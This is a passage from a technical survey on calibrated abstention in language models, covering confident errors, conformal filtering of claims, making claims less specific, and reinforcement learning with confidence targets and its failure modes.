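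The rewards in these experiments were all-or-nothing. The guarantees also cover graded rewards, and Davidov and colleagues propose learning such rewards from people's preferences.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Minimum Bayes risk decoding has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If the model repeats an error in every sample, the error looks safe because the samples agree.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. The instruction-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question answered wrongly at that probability, the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with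 an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 for tuned ones.

Farquhar and colleagues had found semantic entropy much more useful for chat models. The questions may explain part of the difference, since more than half of those Huang and colleagues used came from a dataset with many obscure subjects. Huang and colleagues also sampled in a way that favors probable tokens, which makes answers agree more often.

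*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes highly consistent errors to false information stored in the model, and recommends correcting that information or looking facts up, in addition to measuring uncertainty. The problem may grow as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models express doubt more often, most of the remaining errors are confident ones.

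Wang and Holmes accept that cruder measures may do better if a model is severely miscalibrated, and Johnson and colleagues assume a well-calibrated model. Averaging over several models, as Daheim and colleagues do, helps only if the models make different mistakes. Four versions fine-tuned from the same model probably share most of its misconceptions. Models from different developers may share fewer. Pooling the outputs of three separate language models raised German-to-English translation from 24.6 to 29.1 BLEU but required nine times as many comparisons. Daheim and colleagues didn't test abstention with that combination.

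Davidov and colleagues don't use the model's own distribution as the belief. They estimate value from answers already marked right or wrong, and that estimate can be low for a confident error if the model's activations contain signs of the error. Huang and colleagues found no early signs of confident factual errors in the activations, but they examined only the next token each layer predicted. A network trained to predict mistakes might detect more, and the mathematics results suggest that it does for long solutions.

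### The values someone has to supply

The similarity measure stands in for what a reader values. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share most of their words, so a word-overlap measure gives either one a high utility even when the other is correct. Daheim and Gurevych warn that their rule is optimal only for the chosen utility. They suspect that actionability improved most because the prompt for their utility model listed it first. They say practitioners should define their own criteria. Wang and Holmes also see the freedom to choose a utility as an advantage, and note that a language model can apply detailed instructions about what matters. The decision then depends on how well that model judges answers.

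The utility of abstaining must be on the same scale as the utility of an answer. With BLEU as the utility, someone has to decide how many BLEU points an untranslated sentence is worth. The experiments on abstention mostly avoid this decision by fixing the share of inputs to answer. Davidov and colleagues point out that only the ranking matters in that case, so their value estimates don't need to be calibrated. They concede that calibration matters when a user sets the abstention reward directly, and that the calibration of their estimates could be improved. They also consider a fixed reward too simple, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. The rule can use a different reward for each situation, but someone must still decide what an abstention is worth to the user.

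## Proposal four: judge single claims, then drop them or make them less specific

Returning or withholding a whole answer makes sense when the answer is a date or the name of a city, but less sense when it is a biography. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rule that returns only answers that are probably error-free would withhold this one, even though 19 of its claims are true on average.

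Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, asked five models for biographies and counted an average of 50 atomic claims in each, meaning short standalone statements that each express one piece of information. If each claim is 95% likely to be correct and the claims are independent, a text with 50 of them has an 8% chance of being free of errors. To raise that chance to 80%, each claim would have to be about 99.6% likely to be correct.

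Real claims aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once, and this clustering leaves more of the other texts free of errors. Even so, flawless texts can be rare. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, checked 50 biographies by GPT-4, and only about a quarter had no false or unverifiable claims.

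### Removing the doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto keep the text and delete the claims that are most likely to be wrong. (Mohri also led the work on trained rejectors in proposal one.) Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best score came from sampling five more answers and counting how many of them support the claim.
3. A program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.
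4. GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into a new text, under instructions to add nothing.

Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as right if the reference entails it. This reverses the definition in proposal one, where Lee and colleagues require the answer to entail the reference. If the reference says that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Kentucky" is right. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be a large body of knowledge, such as Wikipedia, so that an answer can add true details and still be right. An answer that makes no claims always counts as right.

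To set the threshold, people mark each claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. Each answer has a safe threshold, the lowest one at which no false claim remains, which is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Suppose nine answers have safe thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the user wants 80% of texts to be free of false claims. The method uses the eighth value, 0.60. If the next question comes from the same source as the first nine, the safe threshold of its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ordering, so the probability that it is at or below 0.60 is 8/10.

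In general, with n calibration answers and a tolerated failure rate α, the method picks the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This gives

P(every claim left in the text is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee applies to whole texts, so with α = 0.2, at least 80% of the filtered texts contain no false claim, on average over questions and calibration sets, and the rest may contain any number of false claims. The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the threshold would then have to be so high that little text survived. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that newer filters can also meet their guarantee and still keep too few claims to be useful.

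With GPT-4, the filter removed a moderate share of the claims. On biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of texts with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On search questions from Natural Questions, removing about a quarter raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing about a tenth had a similar effect. Mohri and Hashimoto annotated only 50 answers for each of the three tasks. When the filter removes every claim, the system abstains on the whole answer. This happened with a biography of a high jumper, for which the merging step produced a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

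Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtering removed much more from the answers of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they asked the model how often people need a shingles vaccine and required a 90% chance of no false claims, the filter deleted almost the entire answer. Across four sets of medical questions, the same requirement left 24% of the claims on average. Combining four existing scores with learned weights raised this to 39%.

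Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary between questions. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that none of those it keeps are false, rather than fixing that probability at 90%. For the shingles answer, the probability was 63%, and the system kept almost all of the text. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. This resembles the classical choice between fixing an error rate and fixing coverage, except that the system makes a separate trade-off for each answer. On biographies, the scores were so weak that the researchers also relaxed the definition of success to allow up to three false claims per text.

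### Vaguer answers instead of deleted ones

Deleting a claim also discards any part of it that the model got right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of Mark Bils's birth date. ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in different samples. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. Removing the claim would drop the whole date, and a rule that chooses among the samples couldn't return "1958".

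Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by writing a new answer. Their method samples several answers and then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. To evaluate it, they built a dataset of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For a person's birthplace, these might be "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". A match at any level counts as accurate, and by this measure the method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Informativeness is 1 for the most specific level and falls by a constant factor with each step down, so the evaluator has to decide how much detail is worth.

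Goren and colleagues extend the idea to long answers with a method called Selective Abstraction. It keeps the terms coverage and selective risk, from the framework El-Yaniv founded with Wiener, but redefines both. The model that wrote a sentence, such as "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", then processes it in four stages.

1. Generation. The model writes its answer as usual.
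2. Atomization. The model splits the answer into atomic claims: Earhart was American, Earhart was an aviator, and Earhart was born on 24 July 1897.
3. Abstraction. The model states its confidence in each claim as a number from 0 to 100. For each claim below the threshold θ, it writes a series of versions, each less specific than the one before and implied by it, and states its confidence in each version. The system picks the most specific version with a confidence above θ, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
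4. Reconstruction. The model combines the selected claims into a fluent text.

Suppose the model is sure of Earhart's nationality and profession but gives these confidences for the birth date:

| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 62 |
| Born in July 1897 | 70 |
| Born in 1897 | 88 |
| Born in the 1890s | 96 |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 99 |

With θ = 85, the result is "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897." With θ = 95, the text gives only the decade of her birth. Removing the claim would omit her birth date at either threshold, and abstaining on the whole answer would also omit her nationality and profession.

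The series of versions gives the system more options than Chow's answer-or-reject choice. A vaguer version is at least as likely to be true as the one before it, since anyone born in 1897, for example, was also born in the 1890s. This works only if the model's versions do get vaguer. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96.2% were less specific than the previous version and implied by it.

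The method also needs confidence scores that rank true claims above false ones. On biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. The probability of "True", the self-evaluation score from proposal two, had an AUROC of only 0.35, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones.

### Risk and retained information

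Risk in this setting is the share of a text's claims that lack support:

risk = 1 − (number of supported claims) / (number of claims).

An automated fact-checker searches Wikipedia for each claim and marks it as unsupported if it finds a contradiction or no evidence, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as an error. Goren and colleagues tested the fact-checker on 500 claims that they had labelled by hand. Of the claims it marked as supported, 92.2% really were (its precision), and it recognised 90.5% of the supported claims (its recall). These figures imply that it accepted about 21 unsupported claims and missed about 26 supported ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in an average, but they can still distort the score of a single text.

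Coverage can no longer be the share of inputs that receive an answer, because every input may receive a vaguer one. Goren and colleagues redefine it as the share of information that survives. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

information = 1 − log(entities that fit the claim) / log(all entities of that type).

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The information in the claim "born in London" is therefore 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844), or about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people, so its information is about 0.28. On this scale, a claim that fits everyone scores 0 and one that fits a single person scores 1. The coverage of a revised text is its total information divided by that of the original. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information,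 while deleting the claim keeps none.

The counts are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. To check them, an AI agent with web access made its own estimates for 500 claims, and a person did so for 100. The information values based on Wikidata correlated at 0.75 with the agent's and 0.80 with the person's. The average errors were 0.135 and 0.113, about the difference in information value between a claim that names London and one that names only England. The measure is therefore better suited to averages over many claims than to comparing two particular ones.

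### How well abstraction works

Goren and colleagues tested the method on 183 biography requests from the FActScore benchmark and 76 questions from LongFact, which covers subjects such as astronomy and biology. Varying θ gives a risk-coverage curve under the new definitions of risk and coverage, and the area under it is again the AURC. The table compares claim removal with abstraction. Its AURC values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

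| Model | Biographies, removal | Biographies, abstraction | Improvement | LongFact, removal | LongFact, abstraction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
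| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |

Of the seven baselines, only claim removal and one other produced a full curve. In the other, the model rewrites each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions. Abstraction's AURC was on average 7% lower than free rewriting's for biographies and 8% lower for LongFact, but the two methods tied on biographies by gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that most of the gain over removal comes from rewriting doubtful claims rather than from the ordered series.

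The other five baselines each give a single result instead of a curve:

- revising the whole answer once
- revising it repeatedly
- asking the model from the start for a level of detail that fits its uncertainty
- Yona and colleagues' method of combining samples
- a method in which the model drafts an answer and then verifies it

At the same coverage, these methods had a higher average risk than abstraction, by 11 to 20 percentage points on biographies and 4 to 26 points on LongFact.

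Part of the advantage of making claims less specific, rather than removing them, may come from how risk is calculated. Suppose 4 of 10 claims are false, and the system spots two of them. Deleting those two leaves 2 false claims out of 8, a risk of 25%. Replacing them with less specific, true claims leaves the same 2 false claims out of 10, a risk of 20%.

High thresholds also produce claims that hardly anyone would want. gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor that had a risk of 70%. At θ = 98, the risk fell to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained, and one remaining claim was that Cukor was an older adult at the end of life.

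Goren and colleagues therefore tested usefulness separately by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and abstracted answers without knowing which was which. It judged the abstracted answer more useful to the person who asked in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called the other 21 ties. A human judge agreed with it on 25 of 30 pairs. But for answers by GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models and the one with the largest improvement in AURC on biographies, the abstracted version won only 3 of 20 comparisons and lost 12. In many of those 12 pairs, the two versions were about equally correct, so abstraction had removed detail without removing an important error. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a lower AURC doesn't always mean a better answer, and that stronger models may gain less from the method.

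Users can choose θ from labelled data, by a procedure similar to Mohri and Hashimoto's. The target is the share of claims that are false, rather than the share of texts that contain a false claim. A 10% target would allow two false claims in a typical 20-claim answer, whereas a 90% guarantee from claim removal means that nine texts in ten contain no false claims.

### The score depends on how the text is split

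Both methods measure how much of a text is right instead of whether it is right. The result depends on how a program splits the text into claims. An example is the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1905." The date is wrong, because Curie won in 1903 and 1911. If a program splits the sentence into two claims, one about who Curie was and one about the prize, half of them are true. If it splits the sentence into four claims, that Curie was born in Poland, was a physicist, won a Nobel Prize, and won one in 1905, three quarters are true.

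A guarantee that no false claim remains is less sensitive to how the text is split, because both splits contain a false claim. But the two-claim split would delete the prize along with the year. Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims are true. They state it for the list of claims rather than the finished text, since there is no agreed way to split a text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) calls the choice of how to split and verify "always underspecified".

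Splitting text into claims can go too far or not far enough. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting in the style of FActScore often breaks claims up too far and loses qualifications. For example, "she said she thought X" becomes "she believed X". Across four fact-checking datasets, this splitting raised a verifier's average accuracy but made the ranking of claims worse on all four. A system that deletes claims below a threshold relies on that ranking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the opposite error, in which a claim with several parts stays whole and the verifier accepts it on evidence for only some of them.

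Splitting claims also doesn't always make them easier to check. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Without matched evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score by 0.07 on another. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions reduced accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the verifier. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting, at two to four times the cost.

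Several papers try to improve how text is split into claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores a split for completeness by estimating whether the claims together entail the original text. *TriQua* (2026) includes the user's question in the prompt as context and keeps negations attached to the verb so that they aren't lost. *Optimizing Decomposition* adjusts the size of the pieces during splitting instead of following one fixed policy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) partly defends atomic claims, because splitting a text into as many facts as it contains avoids the fragments that short claims produce when they are split by a fixed set of questions, such as who, what and when.

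These methods can rule out bad splits, but they can't identify a single correct one. Both splits of the Curie sentence are complete and keep its meaning, yet one gives a score of 50% and the other 75%.

### Claims that depend on one another

Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a merged text is right if and only if each of its claims is right, so people can check each claim once instead of reading every possible shortened text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) singles out this assumption and argues that a filter should keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. In a proof, a true step may lose its justification when the filter deletes the step before it.

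In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong. The filter deleted that step and the final sum, which left a usable partial solution with one power still to work out. But the guarantee does not ensure that the remaining steps will always form a usable argument.

Selective Abstraction can break such links too, by making one claim vague while keeping another that refers to it. Goren and colleagues looked for this in ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b. Among 619 claims, they found 114 links in which one claim supplied the context for another, such as the event it referred to. In 15 of these links, at one or more thresholds, a precise claim depended on a vaguer or missing one. In four of those 15, the remaining claim was no longer clear.

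One likely reason for this low rate is that the model scores all the claims with the whole answer in its context, so linked claims tend to become vague together. Biographies are also an easy case, because most facts about a life can stand alone. Legal arguments and mathematical solutions contain many more links between claims, and Goren and colleagues didn't measure how often abstraction breaks those links.

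### Which claims matter

Scoring an answer by its share of true claims treats every claim as equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists this among the basic assumptions of FActScore, from which both lines of work take their biography task. If an answer about a medicine makes nine correct statements about its history and chemistry but gives the wrong dose, the answer's risk is only 10%, even though the wrong dose could hurt someone.

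Weights are the obvious remedy. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives each claim a weight according to its importance and computes

weighted precision = (total weight of the true claims) / (total weight of all claims).

If the dose has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1, the medical answer scores 9/19, or 47%, instead of 90%. The method takes its weights from a ranking of facts in a reference answer, so that answer has to exist first.

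Even weighted precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a reply that omits the dose would score 100%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, and weights those facts by relevance and salience. Applied to claim removal, such a measure would distinguish deleting a dose from deleting a detail about the inventor.

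The coverage measure of Goren and colleagues weights claims by how specific they are. The year a drug went on sale may narrow down the possible drugs more than its dose does, and would then count for more. Goren and colleagues allow other measures of information, and say that medical or legal uses need their own definitions of risk and coverage. Someone then has to supply the values, as in proposal three.

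### True claims that mislead together

Even if every claim is true, important and well separated from the others, the text as a whole can give a false impression. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. GPT-4o-mini produced them by rewriting accurate summaries of television episodes and books so that the individual claims stay correct but the story becomes wrong. A fact-checker that looks at one claim at a time would find no errors in them.

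The more immediate danger of removing claims is that leaving one out can mislead the reader. Suppose an answer states that a drug is safe for most adults and that it can cause birth defects, and the model is less sure of the second claim. The filter deletes the warning and leaves a true sentence that could mislead a pregnant reader. Making the claim less specific may work better here, because "it can be harmful in some circumstances" still contains a warning.

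Vaguer wording can also shift the emphasis. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-120b attributes the infections in the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak to laboratory contact with animal blood or tissue. The version at θ = 98 attributes them to infected bodily fluids and adds that the virus spreads directly between people. The claims may all be true, but a reader would probably get a different idea of how the outbreak happened.

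Most of the research on misleading omissions concerns news. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions it found into eight types, including missing background, consequences and comparative figures. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites work that turned real news into misinformation by leaving out more and more of it. Those omissions served to deceive. A filter omits claims because they have low scores, but the reader is still missing the same facts.

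True statements can mislead language models too. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly without help and added a passage that was true but didn't apply to the case in question. On average, the models then chose the wrong answer the passage suggested on 29% of the questions. One model did so on 73%, and the other five did so on 16% to 26%. A passage that applied but was false misled them on 75%.

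Software can detect misleading omissions, but not reliably. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that general-purpose models that read text and images often miss news previews that mislead by omission. Models that reason at length caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. A specialised detector trained for the paper did better and can also correct the preview. *Latent Causal Void* tries to write out the missing fact so that a detector can compare the text with it. A filter could use the same method to restore a warning it had deleted, but that warning would be a claim that had failed the confidence test.

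The statistical guarantee is also hard to extend to misleading omissions. Cherian and colleagues show that it covers other kinds of harm, such as toxic content, if an empty text does no harm and deleting claims never makes a text worse. The number of false claims meets both conditions, but a measure that also counts misleading omissions fails the second, because deleting the warning makes the text worse.

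Mohri and Hashimoto's original formulation avoids the second condition. It defines a threshold as safe only if the text is right at that threshold and every higher one. It accepts any yes-or-no standard for what counts as right, as long as a text without claims passes. A judge could therefore count misleading texts as wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. But checking each claim once would no longer be enough. For a biography with 50 claims, the judge might have to read up to 50 shortened versions and would need to know the subject well enough to notice what each one leaves out.

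## Proposal five: train the model to abstain in its own words

The fifth proposal trains the model itself to abstain. "I don't know" is a text like any other, so training can make it more probable on questions the model would get wrong. The first four proposals instead use something outside the model to determine what to withhold, either a rejector, a threshold on a score, a utility comparison or a filter for claims.

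The case for this approach begins with evidence that models often have the information they need to abstain but answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models just before each wrote its first token, and compared the highest score among tokens that start an abstention with the highest score among all other tokens. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the other token scored at least as high as the abstention token, and the model nearly always went on to answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found something similar in written reasoning. When Qwen3-4B wrote that a problem lacked a necessary fact, it still made up the fact and gave an answer more than 40% of the time.

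### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way researchers score models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may grade an abstention lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

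*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. Developers who use such rankings to choose models and training methods will tend to choose the ones that guess. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

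### Confidence targets

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to add a confidence target t to each question and tell the model how the scoring works. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

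With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this target as 2, but its formula gives 3, as the 2026 paper has it. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

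| Target t | Cost of an error | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c. Chow's costs are 0 for a right answer, c for a rejection and 1 for an error. Subtracting each cost from 1 gives scores of 1, 1 − c and 0. Subtracting 1 − c from each score and dividing by c gives 1, 0 and −(1 − c)/c, which are the scores above.

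The probability p is the chance that the answer is right in any wording, so it plays the same role as η(x) in proposal one. Nobody has to calculate p. An evaluator can vary t and check whether the model's answers are right often enough at each target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration and note that it avoids the problem of the many ways to phrase a correct answer.

Error penalties are an old idea, but earlier tests mostly applied them without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties. A single model can score best at every penalty level if the penalty is stated in the question.

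Stating the target in the prompt helps somewhat even without training. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score at that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

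### Teaching a model to abstain

The simplest form of training uses supervised examples. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, find the ones beyond its knowledge, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several such methods, including R-Tuning, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They point out that the labels are specific to the version of the model that produced them, like the labels for a trained rejector in proposal one.

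Reinforcement learning avoids the separate labelling step by rewarding the replies the model writes during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a target of t = 0.5. The model replies to each question several times, and the training algorithm makes replies more probable if they score above the average for that question and less probable if they score below it. If the model gives two wrong answers and two abstentions, a scheme that gives −1 to every reply that isn't correct scores all four the same, and the model learns nothing from the question. With *TruthRL*'s rewards the average is −0.5, so the abstentions become more probable and the errors less probable.

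### When penalties lead to constant abstention

A perfectly rational test-taker would respond to the penalties by following Chow's rule. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained in small steps can instead drift towards abstaining on everything.

In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts the number v. Reinforcement learning usually also includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. With m for the expected score of answering, v₀ for the original value of v and β for the strength of the anchor, the push on v for a question is

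p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the anchor that should pull it back shrinks along with the reward.

If v could change separately for each question, the model would still learn to answer the ones it can answer correctly. But questions share the model's parameters, so losses on hard questions also lower v on easy ones. The collapse therefore happens only if answering every question in the training set would lose points overall. It is hard to notice because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model abstains more often.

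Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still knew the answers, and was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers made it reply. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000.

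A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 1.0, though the mean reached only 0.65.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, adds another problem because it divides each reply's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. After the division, the answer counts as +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, GRPO trains the model towards a 50% threshold whatever target the designer chose. *TruthRL* uses GRPO yet reduces errors without a collapse. Che and colleagues argue that its penalty is already 1, so the division doesn't change the threshold, and that answering everything may not have lost points on its training data.

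Their own solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence r between 0 and 1. The reward is

2 · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − r)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence. On its own it would also reward ignorance on hard questions: a model that is right 40% of the time and says so earns 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. The extra points for correct answers remove that incentive.

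With the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The system abstains only after training, when someone sets a threshold on r, which in these experiments came from a small predictor attached to the model's internal state. The repair therefore brings back the gate that proposal five was meant to remove.

### Fewer errors or just fewer answers?

Varying the threshold on a score gives an entire risk-coverage curve, but a model trained to abstain gives a single point. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparisons misleading. In their example, one model attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Errors make up 0.05% of all the first model's replies and 8% of the second's. But the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.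 Even abstaining at random lowers the share of questions that end in an error.

They therefore compare methods at matched coverage, setting the threshold so that the system using it answers the same share of questions as the trained model. They also separate errors avoided by abstaining from errors avoided by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A trained model also abstains on 30 questions, including 24 it used to get wrong, but it has learned to answer four more of the others correctly. It makes 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%, even though it is no better at choosing when to abstain.

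Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three sets of factual questions. When the models trained with *TruthRL* abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. A threshold on semantic entropy, applied to the original model at the same coverage, did about as well, at 84.6%. A threshold on the average token log-probability reached only 59.5%. *TruthRL*'s remaining advantage came from better answers.

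The obvious alternative is to train the model for accuracy alone and apply a threshold afterwards. The table gives error rates on answered questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations.

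| Trained method, which sets the coverage | Its own error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
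| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model, which needs no training. The result against *TruthRL* was much closer. The accuracy-trained model with a probe had a lower error rate than *TruthRL* in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, *TruthRL* was better by 0.3 points on average.

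The evidence on control is stronger. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 75% for an abstention reward of 0.5, or above 25% for a reward of −0.5. A model that followed these incentives would answer many more questions in the second case. But in eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three abstention rewards, and it didn't always rise as the reward fell. Adding a threshold to a trained model can only lower coverage further, since it can't recover answers the model never wrote.

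### A second comparison from the same month

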